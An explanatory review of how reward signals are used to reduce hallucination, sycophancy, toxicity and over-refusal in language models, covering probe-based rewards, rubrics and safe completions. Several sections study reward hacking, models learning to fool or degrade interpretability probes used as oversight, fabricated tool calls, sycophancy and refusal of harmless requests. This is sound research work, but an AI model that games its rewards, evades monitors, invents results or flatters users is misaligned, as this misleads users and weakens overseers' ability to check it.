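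If they do differ, it is unclear why the model still makes the false claims. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary for general readers with the same title as the paper, offers some possible explanations. Models also learn to write fiction, where making things up is correct, and a given prompt may not be clearly a request for facts. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. The parts of the network that check facts may be poorly connected to the parts that produce the text. These are conjectures, but other experiments confirm that activations can hold information that a model's answers don't reflect.

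*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examined models that reinforcement learning had taught to bluff. Before this training, the researchers fitted a probe to tell questions with derivable answers from questions without them. In the ten runs where one starting model's honesty collapsed, the probe still generally scored questions with derivable answers higher than the others (AUROC 0.92 to 0.99). But its original cut-off of zero had become unreliable, because the average score for questions without derivable answers was now above it.

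### How RLFR works

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They first had it write about 77,000 detailed answers to questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, split the answers into about 5 million claims and checked each claim twice with web searches. A verdict counted only if both checks agreed. Gemini found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided. The researchers then trained probes to predict these verdicts from Gemma's activations, so that they would not need the expensive checks during reinforcement learning.

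Suppose Gemma writes that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951. One probe finds the claim by estimating, for each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the previous token. A second probe uses the activations across the claim to estimate the probability that it is false. If that probability is at least 0.7, the program flags the claim.

The program then tells the model, in a separate context, that a grader has flagged part of a student's answer. The model must write a short continuation that maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. A good retraction here would say that the birth year may be wrong, and a good correction would replace 1951 with 1955.

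Two more probes supply the reward, one for retractions and one for corrections. They were trained on Gemini's grades of about 660,000 attempts by the original model to repair false claims. Gemini accepted 69% of the retractions but only 15% of the corrections, most of which failed to address the error. Without some adjustment, a model could therefore earn a high reward by retracting everything.

A correction earns its probe's estimate of the probability that it fixes the error, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. For a retraction, the program first subtracts an amount λ from the estimate, applies the same limits and multiplies the result by 0.65. After each step it updates λ:

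λ ← λ + 0.2 · (r − 0.4)

where r is the share of repairs that are retractions. When this share rises above 40%, λ grows and retractions become less rewarding. The original Gemma model also judges whether each repair is readable and specific. Vague repairs earn 0 and illegible ones earn −0.2.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the repair, not those of the model being trained. Training lasted 360 steps, with 32 alternative repairs for each flagged claim. With one repair per flag, the share of correctly flagged errors that the model fixed rose from 4% to 17%, and the share it properly retracted rose from 13% to 36%.

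### Where the 58% reduction comes from

On 999 new questions, RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58%. This figure is for the full system, which keeps running the probes while the trained model writes. For each flagged claim, the system samples 32 repairs, picks the most common action and then the repair with the highest probe score. It inserts that repair into the text, and the model continues from there.

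The table follows the number of unsupported claims per answer, averaged over three runs.

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Repairs inserted into the running text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the repairs themselves | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 10-point improvement is a side effect, because training rewarded only the repairs and not the answers being repaired. The trained model made about as many claims per answer on its own as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Many other rewards for factual precision do make models say less, but their reductions were much larger than RLFR's 10%.

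The 35 points come from fewer new errors in the text after each repair. An early correction can prevent later claims that build on the mistake, and earlier corrections in the text may also make the model's later output more cautious. Much of this effect requires no reinforcement learning. Goodfire reports that inserting the original model's repairs gave about 25 points.

The last 13 points are a net figure. About 3.1 repairs per answer succeeded, but the system also changed or withdrew about 0.9 true claims, each of which counts as a new error.

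A fair way to measure what reinforcement learning added is to compare the trained model with the original, using the same probes and inserted repairs. With one repair sampled per flag, errors fell by about 57% with the trained model and 31% with the original, so reinforcement learning accounts for a substantial part of the reduction, but less than half. Prasad and colleagues also tried supervised training on the labelled repairs, which gave a 39% reduction in a single run and didn't reduce errors in the model's unaided answers.

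### What the probes miss

In use, with repairs inserted into the text, the detection probes had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so about one flag in seven fell on a true claim and the probes missed 44% of the false claims. Of the false claims they caught, the system fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and failed to resolve the other 42%.

Wrong flags became more harmful after training. When the probes flagged a true claim, the original model maintained it 38% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. Only retractions and corrections can earn a positive reward, so the model had no reason to learn when to defend a flagged claim. Rewarding the model for defending true claims would require training examples in which the flag was wrong, but the researchers trained their reward probes only on claims that Gemini had found unsupported.

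A bad repair can also spoil the rest of an answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the trained model first corrected an invented detail about a raid on a logging operation. It later wrote that it did not know of the case, and from then on it alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had said. About 3% of answers broke down in this way.

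Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same prompts and search tools, both labelled the probes' training data and counted the errors in the test, so its own mistakes can't be detected from the 58% figure. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but did not publish an error rate.

### Cost and side effects

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818. Using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. The Gemini figure is based on 32,768 repairs per step for 300 steps at $35 per 1,000 searches, and excludes Gemini's other charges.

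The comparison also leaves out the cost of the labels that trained the probes. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded 660,000 repairs. If each request used one search at the same price, that labelling cost about $58,000. The probes would still be cheaper, but by a factor of about 6 for a single training run, or more if several runs share the same probes.

Gemma could grade its own repairs in writing, which would cost less than using Gemini as the judge. Prasad and colleagues tested this by sampling 256 repairs per flagged claim from the original model. Choosing among them by Gemma's written scores gave a successful repair 22% of the time, compared with 34% for probe scores. In an earlier version of the project, using the written scores as training rewards made the model hallucinate more. However, the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while the judge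 had only a prompt. The comparison therefore shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that a judge trained on the same labels would do worse.

The training seems to have had few side effects. Scores on ten benchmarks stayed close to the original model's, and the largest fall was 2 points, on the general-knowledge test MMLU. But some of these measurements may be too crude to reveal damage. The researchers measured the original model at 23% on a mathematics benchmark where Google reports 84%, probably because they prompted the model and extracted its answers differently. When Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers, it preferred the trained model's answer 51% of the time, so training had hardly changed the overall quality of the writing.

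### The dispute over training on internal signals

Optimising a model against an internal signal, as these methods do, may make the signal unreliable. This matters beyond hallucination because some researchers hope to use interpretability, the study of models' internals, to test independently whether a model is honest or safe. Some critics call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique".

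Goodfire's main reply is that RLFR runs its reward probes on a frozen copy of the model. The probes never read the activations of the model being trained, so that model can change its score only by changing what it writes. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes this as working with the training process instead of against it, because the easiest way for the model to earn more reward is to learn to write better repairs.

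The company also has evidence that the probes still worked after training. When the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose among 32 repairs, the chosen repairs succeeded 55.3% of the time, compared with 55.5% when the probes ran on the frozen copy. The detection probes caught 61% of the false claims in the trained model's unaided answers, compared with 62% in the original model's answers.

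This is good evidence about these probes after this amount of training, but Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation could change the result. It is also weak evidence about other tools, such as detectors of deliberate deception. The frozen copy doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking, because it still scores the trained model's text, and a false correction that scores highly gets the same reward as a true one.

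Goodfire proposes training a model with one set of interpretability tools and auditing it with another, so that the audit remains an independent test. The training tools would need little compute, while the auditing tools would be slower and more thorough. The company says the plan is still hypothetical and acknowledges that its tools may rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information. If so, a change that defeats one tool could affect the others too.

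Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on these methods in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). Nanda argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that there is no reason in principle to accept this for a model's behaviour but not for its internals. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final test, because no existing lie detector for models seems trustworthy.

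One commenter on Nanda's post replies that this misses the value of a detector that has never been used in training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and internals independently, but one who trains on internals may have no independent check left. The commenter also expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it does damage. Nanda answers that interpretability includes many tools, and that if one kind of probe fails, others may still work. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether damage to one tool spreads to others, which Nanda lists as an open question.

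### Evidence from other experiments

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that probes for toxic language stayed accurate when they were used to choose the preferred answer in each pair for DPO, but not when they were used to guide supervised training. New probes fitted after training were accurate. The DPO result is mildly encouraging for RLFR, which also uses probes only to score finished text.

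A harder test is to adjust the model's weights directly to improve the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did this with probes for harmful and dishonest answers. When the harmfulness probes were fixed, training met its objective, but the model kept giving harmful answers. Refitting the probes after every update gave much better results. Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on a test of whether models contradict their stated beliefs under pressure.

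New probes, fitted to the finished models, detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. Nanda had guessed that repeatedly retraining a probe would be more dangerous than keeping it fixed, because it could leave a model that no probe can read, but that didn't happen here. The researchers tested the new probes on the same kind of examples they had used to fit them, so the result doesn't show whether the probes would work equally well on other kinds.

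Like RLFR, *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model, in this case to reduce padding in the model's reasoning. Parekh and Goyal stopped the model after each step, made it answer, and labelled every step after the first correct answer as padding. They then trained a probe to recognise padding steps. During GRPO, a rollout with a high average padding score received no reward, even if its final answer was correct.

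On programming problems, the share of rollouts that the probe marked as padded fell from 27% to 8%. GPT-4.1, which didn't see the probe's scores, rated 73% of the new model's reasoning as free of padding, compared with 49% after ordinary training. The original probe still separated padded from unpadded reasoning perfectly on new examples the researchers labelled. But the final model solved 24 of the 131 test problems, compared with 28 after ordinary training. With one training run per method, the difference could be chance. Parekh and Goyal report higher accuracy on these problems only when they compare each model's best result during training.

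The closest later test on hallucination is by Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*. Their system rewords a question, selects passages from supplied documents and writes an answer. The internal signal is the size of the outputs from certain attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens. A small classifier, trained on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, converts these sizes into a risk H between 0 and 1. The reward is

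R = α · F1 − λ · H

where F1 here measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, and α and λ are fixed weights. With Qwen3-8B, 21.2% of answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 32.0% for the best competing system. The improvement was smaller with two Llama models, at 5.6 and 3.3 points.

The classifier is weak, with an AUROC of 0.76 on new TruthfulQA pairs, but removing it from the system lowered the main measure of correctness by 3.3 points on average. Jia and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to the task reward.

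Raising an internal score doesn't always improve behaviour. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes a small experiment on Octo, a model that controls a robot arm, in a simulator. Some of Octo's internal features seemed to be associated with success, so the researchers sampled several movements and chose the ones that scored highest on those features. This raised the internal score well above that of randomly chosen movements. But the robot completed its task in only one of four trials, the same as with random choices, whereas the unmodified model succeeded in all four. The experiment involved no training and very few trials, so it provides little evidence about language models, but a feature that helps to predict success may still be a poor target for optimisation.

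## Automatic penalties for harmful, sycophantic and other unwanted outputs

A program can detect some unwanted outputs exactly, such as a missing tag or a call to a nonexistent tool. Detecting toxic language requires a classifier trained on examples, and detecting harmful advice or flattery requires a written standard and a judge to apply it. The less exactly designers can define a fault, the more likely they are to penalise good outputs too, which can teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

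### Faults that a program can detect

A format check compares an output with a fixed pattern, as in the reward for reasoning tags in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. Repetition is almost as easy to measure, by calculating the share of three-word sequences in an output that have already occurred in it. If a model writes "The cello is old" three times in a row, 6 of the 10 sequences are repeats, so the program could subtract 0.6 from the reward. This rule would also penalise deliberate repetition, such as the chorus of a song.

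DeepSeek-R1's language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the target language, has a similar weakness. It gives 0.9 both to a 100-word English answer that quotes ten words of a French poem and to one that switches to French for ten words by mistake. These measures are exact, but they only approximate what designers want, so designers usually give them a small weight.

*MATCH* (2026) applies this to agents, which are language models that call tools, or outside programs such as a calculator or a weather service. Its reward is

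r = λ · (format score) + (tool score)

where λ is small, so a tidy but wrong call earns little. The tool score also has a gate, which gives credit for a call's arguments only if the model has named the right tool. Without the gate, a model could call the wrong tool, fill in some arguments correctly and still collect part of the reward.

### Invented tool calls

An agent hallucinates a tool when it calls one that does not exist or uses an irrelevant one as if it could do the job. A program can catch an invented tool by checking its name against the list of available tools. A made-up tool result in ordinary prose is harder to catch.

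For *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required a particular tool, such as a request for the current time in Park Forest Village, and then withheld that tool. The requests covered 296 tools. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that the tool was missing, and an LLM judge counted how often the model hallucinated instead. The last column of the table shows the score on ordinary tasks where tools were available.

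| Model | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning on tool use, without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After reinforcement learning on tool use, with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning model told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
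| Reasoning model after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Reinforcement learning with written reasoning doubled the model's score on tool tasks, but the model then hallucinated almost every time the right tool was missing. Training only on grade-school mathematics also increased tool hallucination. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the factor most closely associated with the increase, because tool training that required the model to reason first was otherwise identical to tool training that didn't. But the reasoning model also learned the tool tasks much better, so it may have hallucinated more because it had learned more thoroughly that calling a tool earns a reward.

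For DPO, the preferred response admitted that a tool was missing when it was, and called the tool correctly when it was available. DPO reduced hallucination substantially but also removed about half of the gain in the task score. Yin and colleagues call the trade-off between reliability and usefulness unavoidable. One added instruction and one DPO recipe are too little evidence for that conclusion, and they acknowledge that they did not explore new reward designs.

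If the training tasks always came with the tools they required, the model was never rewarded for saying that one was missing. Right-or-wrong grading of factual questions encourages guessing in the same way. An experiment could test this by withholding the tool in some training tasks and rewarding the model for saying so. In a related approach, *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* lets models put off a tool call, ask for clarification or switch tools, and reports fewer tool hallucinations and more reliable performance. The size of the trade-off may therefore depend on whether training offers a useful alternative to calling a tool.

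### Classifiers for toxic language

No simple rule separates toxic from acceptable language, so classifiers learn the difference from examples that people have labelled. An early one was Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit whose scores estimate how likely readers are to find a text toxic. In *Quark* (2022), Lu, Welleck and colleagues used these scores as a reward to make GPT-2's output less toxic.

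A DeepMind study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), had already found that reducing toxicity scores made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong interventions, human raters also often disagreed with the toxicity classifier when it still scored an output as toxic.

Later classifiers cover more kinds of harm, but their results still differ. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used three automatic tools to score replies to 790 unsafe prompts from an OpenAI model with no special safety training. The share of replies without unsafe content was 69% according to the researchers' own grader, 74% according to a moderation classifier and 86% according to Meta's Llama Guard 2. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of unsafe content, so choosing a classifier also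 means choosing which definition to enforce.

### Written principles and yes-or-no rules

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a training method based on a short list of written principles. A model first drafted a reply to a harmful request, criticised the draft using one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten replies. The model then produced pairs of replies, and a language model chose the one in each pair that better followed a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People still wrote the principles and supplied the preference labels for helpfulness, but the language model supplied those for harmlessness.

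In Anthropic's tests, people found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels at a similar level of helpfulness. The models were also less evasive and tended to explain their objections instead of just declining. But with too much training, their responses became harsh or included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Their method, Rule-Based Rewards (RBR), breaks a detailed policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "uses judgemental language". The policy determines which combination is best for each kind of request. A request for criminal advice should get a brief refusal without a lecture, a message from someone considering self-harm should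 get an empathetic reply, and a harmless question about a dangerous subject should get an answer.

A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true of a reply. The total reward is

r = (score from a human-preference reward model) + Σ wᵢφᵢ

The researchers found the weights wᵢ from about 6,700 prompts with four machine-written replies each. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two poor refusals and a reply with the forbidden content. For each pair in which the policy ranks one reply above the other, the fitting procedure minimises

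max( 0, 1 + r(worse reply) − r(better reply) )

This is zero only if the better reply scores at least one point higher than the worse one. The rules therefore correct the human-preference score where it ranks replies wrongly. That score was based only on comparisons of helpfulness, and it did not distinguish ideal refusals from poor ones or from forbidden content.

RBR still depends on human data. The preference reward model learned from people's comparisons, and the researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to improve the grader's instructions. They compared RBR with a model that had no safety training and with one that used human safety labels. For each model, the next table shows the share of replies without forbidden content and the share of harmless requests it didn't refuse. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

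| Safety training | No forbidden content, human check | Harmless requests not refused, human check | No forbidden content, unsafe prompts | XSTest questions not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| RBR | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

RBR removed most of the unsafe replies and added almost no refusals of harmless requests. Training on human labels produced the safest model, but also the one that refused harmless requests most often. Mu and colleagues prefer RBR because it has the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of safety and willingness to answer, at 97.1 against 91.7 for human labels. The model without safety training also scores higher than the one trained on human labels, at 95.8, so the ranking depends heavily on treating a dangerous reply and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad. A developer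 more worried about dangerous replies could reasonably prefer the model trained on human labels.

The grader's ability also affected over-refusal. The smallest of four graders judged the hand-labelled statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests, but safety hardly changed, so measuring safety alone would have missed the problem.

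### Rubrics with adjustable weights

Rubric rewards extend this approach to almost any quality that a judge can score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own criteria and treats an answer key as a rubric with a single criterion, weighted 1. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which using answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone.

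A rubric's weights determine how much harm a given amount of helpfulness can offset. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) made those weights explicit. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They kept 89 items for their experiments and had each of three open models score and rank sets of candidate replies. The researchers then fitted weights that reproduced the rankings, changed some of them by hand and fine-tuned each model on the candidates with the highest total scores. The method used little human data apart from the constitution and existing prompts.

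Increasing the weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful but also more harmful, even on kinds of harmful request that were absent from training. The researchers chose prompts for which people had judged the more helpful of two replies to be less safe, so the two goals were bound to conflict. The test shows that a developer can choose how much safety to trade for helpfulness, but the trade-off may not be as severe on ordinary requests. The training also selected from a fixed pool of replies, so it doesn't show how a model would exploit the rubric during reinforcement learning.

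### Combining helpfulness and harm

How a reward combines helpfulness and harm scores can determine whether a model answers or refuses. Suppose a judge scores a detailed answer to a risky question 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harm, and a plain refusal 0.2 for helpfulness and 0 for harm. One reward subtracts half the harm score from the helpfulness score, another multiplies helpfulness by 1 minus harm, and a third uses a hard gate that gives zero whenever harm exceeds 0.5. The table also includes a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details.

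| Output | Helpfulness | Harm | Subtraction | Multiplication | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Only the gate gives the refusal a higher reward than the detailed answer. If a GRPO group contained just those two rollouts, the subtraction and multiplication rewards would both reinforce the harmful answer.

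Subtracting a harm penalty from the reward gives harm a fixed weight. In this example the weight is 0.5, but it would have to be above about 1.17 for the refusal to score higher. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, adjusts the weight during training to keep average harm within a limit, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance.

With multiplication, harm lowers the reward more when the answer is more helpful, and a completely harmful answer always gets a reward of zero. But enough helpfulness can still make up for moderate harm. The detailed answer gets a higher reward than the refusal until its harm rises above about 0.78.

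The gate enforces a limit on harm, but near that limit a small change in the judge's score can change the reward sharply. If the judge rated the detailed answer's harm at 0.49 instead of 0.51, the answer's reward would jump from 0 to 0.9. A model could learn to write answers that fall just below the limit, or that only look that way to the judge. Answers above the limit all get a reward of 0, whether they are borderline or catastrophic, so the gate gives no incentive to make a failing answer less harmful.

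When the partial answer is included, multiplication gives it the highest reward because it is useful and mostly safe. Subtraction still favours the detailed answer. The outcome therefore depends on both the formula and whether the model ever produces a good alternative to answering in full or refusing.

### Safe completions

OpenAI used the multiplication rule to train GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier OpenAI models had learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. In one example, o3 gave detailed instructions for setting off a pyrotechnic device from a distance, but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

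In safe-completion training, one model scores how well the reply follows the safety policy, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h · s

A severe violation sets s to 0 and removes the whole reward, while a minor one removes part of it. The helpfulness score also credits refusals that include an explanation and safe alternatives. In the worked example, raising the refusal's helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.5 would lift it above the detailed answer's 0.36.

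Before reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues fine-tune the model on examples of full answers, safe partial answers and refusals with alternatives. Another model, which is shown the policy, writes these examples, and a judge model filters out the unsafe ones. People write the policy, and its test for criminal advice is now whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. The researchers don't explain what the two scoring models learned from, so human preferences may have shaped those too.

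The best-controlled test compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious requests, except for a small decline on malicious requests for illegal advice. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and unclear requests, and by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones.

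The large gain on malicious requests partly follows from how the researchers measured helpfulness. Their scale counted only safe replies. It scored plain refusals lowest and gave higher scores to safety information and alternatives, which the training had rewarded. The modest gains on harmless requests suggest less over-refusal, although the researchers didn't report a separate refusal rate for those requests.

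People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions when they judged replies to 2,000 prompts related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

Unsafe replies also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may not explain the whole difference, but the controlled comparison showed a shift in the same direction.

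### Penalties for sycophancy

A sycophantic model changes its answer to suit the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief the user has signalled, while other researchers include any unjustified shift towards the user's opinion. Sycophancy often can't be detected from a single reply, because the model may be agreeing with a user who happens to be right. Automatic penalties therefore compare the model's answers with and without the user's influence.

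Gaebler and colleagues did this by removing the user's opinion from the prompt and sampling a new reply. To test the models, they asked them to rate the same text after a user said they liked or disliked it, and measured the difference between the ratings. A stronger penalty reduced the difference in all three models, including on arguments, which were absent from training. Some difference remained, partly because the judge made mistakes.

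Their explicit weights also showed that an LLM judge can reward behaviour its instructions discourage. Gemma's rankings produced a positive weight for sycophancy, although the constitution that guided them discourages it. The researchers could see the error and reverse the sign, which would be harder with a reward model that produces only a total score.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to penalise yielding to pressure without also penalising a response to evidence. They paired each question with two texts that supported opposite conclusions, while a user who claimed authority always asserted the same one. A model that always disagreed with the user would therefore fail when the text supported them. The reward used a small language-inference model to compare each reply with the model's own reply to the same text without pressure. Its five parts covered:

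- not contradicting the reply given without pressure
- supporting the same conclusion as that reply
- following the text when it opposed the user
- avoiding hedging and agreement with the user's opinion
- factual correctness, for mathematics and physics only

When the researchers left out the penalty for hedging and agreement, the model's score for generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.29 while the other measures barely changed. Training was also unstable without safeguards. In one run, replies shrank to fewer than 60 tokens of hedging by step 400. To prevent this, they used a KL penalty with β = 0.2, which is 200 times the value used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

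On a separate test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate fell by about 16 or 17 percentage points in each of five models but remained between 53% and 64%. Training against claims of authority also didn't help models challenge a false premise in a user's question or stop siding with users in moral disputes. Because the reward usually compares a model's reply with its own earlier one, it can preserve an error that the model makes without any pressure.

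Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used no correct answers and no judge. They sampled 64 replies to each true-or-false question, all with the same misleading opinion from a user. Each reply gave an answer and a prediction of how common the answer "true" would be. The main part of the reward is

ln( share of replies with this answer / predicted share )

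where the predicted share is a geometric mean over the group. Suppose a user wrongly insists that a statement is true, 60% of the replies agree, and every reply predicted 70%. Agreeing earns ln(0.6/0.7), or −0.15, and disagreeing earns ln(0.4/0.3), or +0.29. Training reinforces the minority answer because it is more common than expected, whereas a reward for agreement between rollouts would reinforce the majority answer.

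Another part of the reward favours accurate predictions, and without it the reduction in sycophancy disappeared. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, an honest answer earns more on average than a sycophantic one in a large enough group. "Honest" here means faithful to the model's own belief, so the reward can't correct a misconception the model already holds. The reward also doesn't distinguish a group that always states its belief from one that always states the opposite, and it relies on the starting model being mostly honest.

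In a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. This was about as good as reinforcement learning with the correct answers. However, the test had only 100 questions, and each configuration was trained only once. In one run, another model, Phi-3, ended up always giving the same answer. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, so a sycophancy score is informative only alongside accuracy.

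### Why factual errors are different

Factual errors are easier to define than harm. A checker can compare Yo-Yo Ma's birth year with a source, and the correct answer is the same for every user and developer. Whether an explanation of a pyrotechnic circuit is harmful depends on its detail and on what the reader could do with it, and two careful developers might set different limits. A checker can also split a long factual answer fairly naturally into separate claims, but judging instructions one step at a time can miss the danger of harmless steps combined.

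Factual errors are often harder to detect than a judgemental tone or an unnecessary refusal. A grader can recognise those from the prompt and the reply, but a wrong date looks just like a right one. Mu and colleagues' largest grader was more accurate on its yes-or-no statements than Claude Sonnet 5 was on the Japanese social-media claims. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the factual one required the model to interpret outside evidence as well as the reply. Sycophancy can be easier to detect than factual errors because a change in the model's answer may reveal it even when nobody knows the right answer.

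Penalties for factual errors also have a limit that most of the other penalties don't. A model can leave out an insult, close a tag or decline to give dangerous instructions whatever it knows, but it can't supply a birth year it never learned. Without a source to consult, it can avoid getting the year wrong only by abstaining or giving a less specific answer. A better judge could in principle remove most over-refusal of harmless requests by showing the model where the boundary lies. But even a perfect fact-checker can't remove all over-abstention, because a model that is unsure of a fact will sometimes withhold an answer that would have been right.

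## What human preference labels provide that automatic rewards do not

People can help train a model by judging whether its output is true or by choosing which output they prefer. Checking the truth takes research, which Tian and colleagues estimate at about nine minutes for a short biography, while stating a preference usually takes one reading of each answer. RLHF uses preferences, so it rewards truth only as far as truth affects people's choices.

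### When people prefer the false answer

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two answers to a question about the capital of Australia. One is just "Canberra". The other is that the capital is Sydney, the country's largest and most iconic city. A labeller who doesn't know the capital may prefer the Sydney answer because it is fuller and sounds confident.

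Suppose labellers compare many such pairs, each with one true and one false answer. They recognise the false answer 30% of the time and otherwise choose the more confident answer, which is the false one in 70% of pairs. The true answer then wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% of the comparisons, while the more confident answer wins 79%. A reward model trained on these choices would learn much more about confidence than about truth. If the labellers recognised the false answer 80% of the time, the true answer would win 86% of the comparisons.

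Preference labels are a better guide to truth when labellers can see the evidence. This may be why RLHF roughly halved InstructGPT's rate of made-up content on tasks with a supplied text. Labellers can check such an answer by reading the text, but they have to search for sources to check a biography that the model wrote from memory.

The evidence that people favour confident or long answers is partly indirect. Chaduvula and colleagues cite earlier research for it and don't measure it themselves. *FLAME*, a 2024 project on factual accuracy by Lin, Gao and colleagues, also cites findings that the usual rewards favour long, detailed answers and that a single preference score under-represents factuality. Both projects instead measured how training on preferences affects a model's accuracy.

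### How preference training affected accuracy

Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each of 20,000 further instructions and rated how well each answer followed its instruction. The researchers used these ratings to make preference pairs for DPO. For factual requests, they also made pairs by ranking the answers on factual precision, which a program measured using retrieved documents.

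The table shows the biography results. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo picked a model's answers to general requests over those of the model trained only on the instruction-following pairs.

| Training | Factual precision | Facts per biography: correct / wrong | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Then instruction-following pairs | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
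| Then factuality pairs | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Then both kinds of pair | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat, trained by Meta with RLHF | 33.2% | 23.4 / 43.6 | 66.2% |

Training on the instruction-following pairs made biographies 22% longer. The model stated 11.7 more facts in each, but the number of correct facts rose by only 3.5. The share of facts that were correct also fell slightly on one of two other sets of factual requests, but rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on the other. The number of wrong facts per answer rose on all three sets. Training on both kinds of pair removed more than half of the errors that the instruction-following pairs had added to biographies, without lowering the win rate.

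Lin and colleagues trained their own models without human preference labels, so a language model's preferences alone were enough to encourage longer and less accurate biographies. Llama-2-Chat, the only model in the table trained on human preferences, had the lowest precision and the highest win rate. But Meta also used different data for its supervised training, so RLHF may not explain the whole difference. In Tian and colleagues' tests of smaller models, Llama-2-Chat had a slightly lower error rate on biographies than a model with supervised training only.

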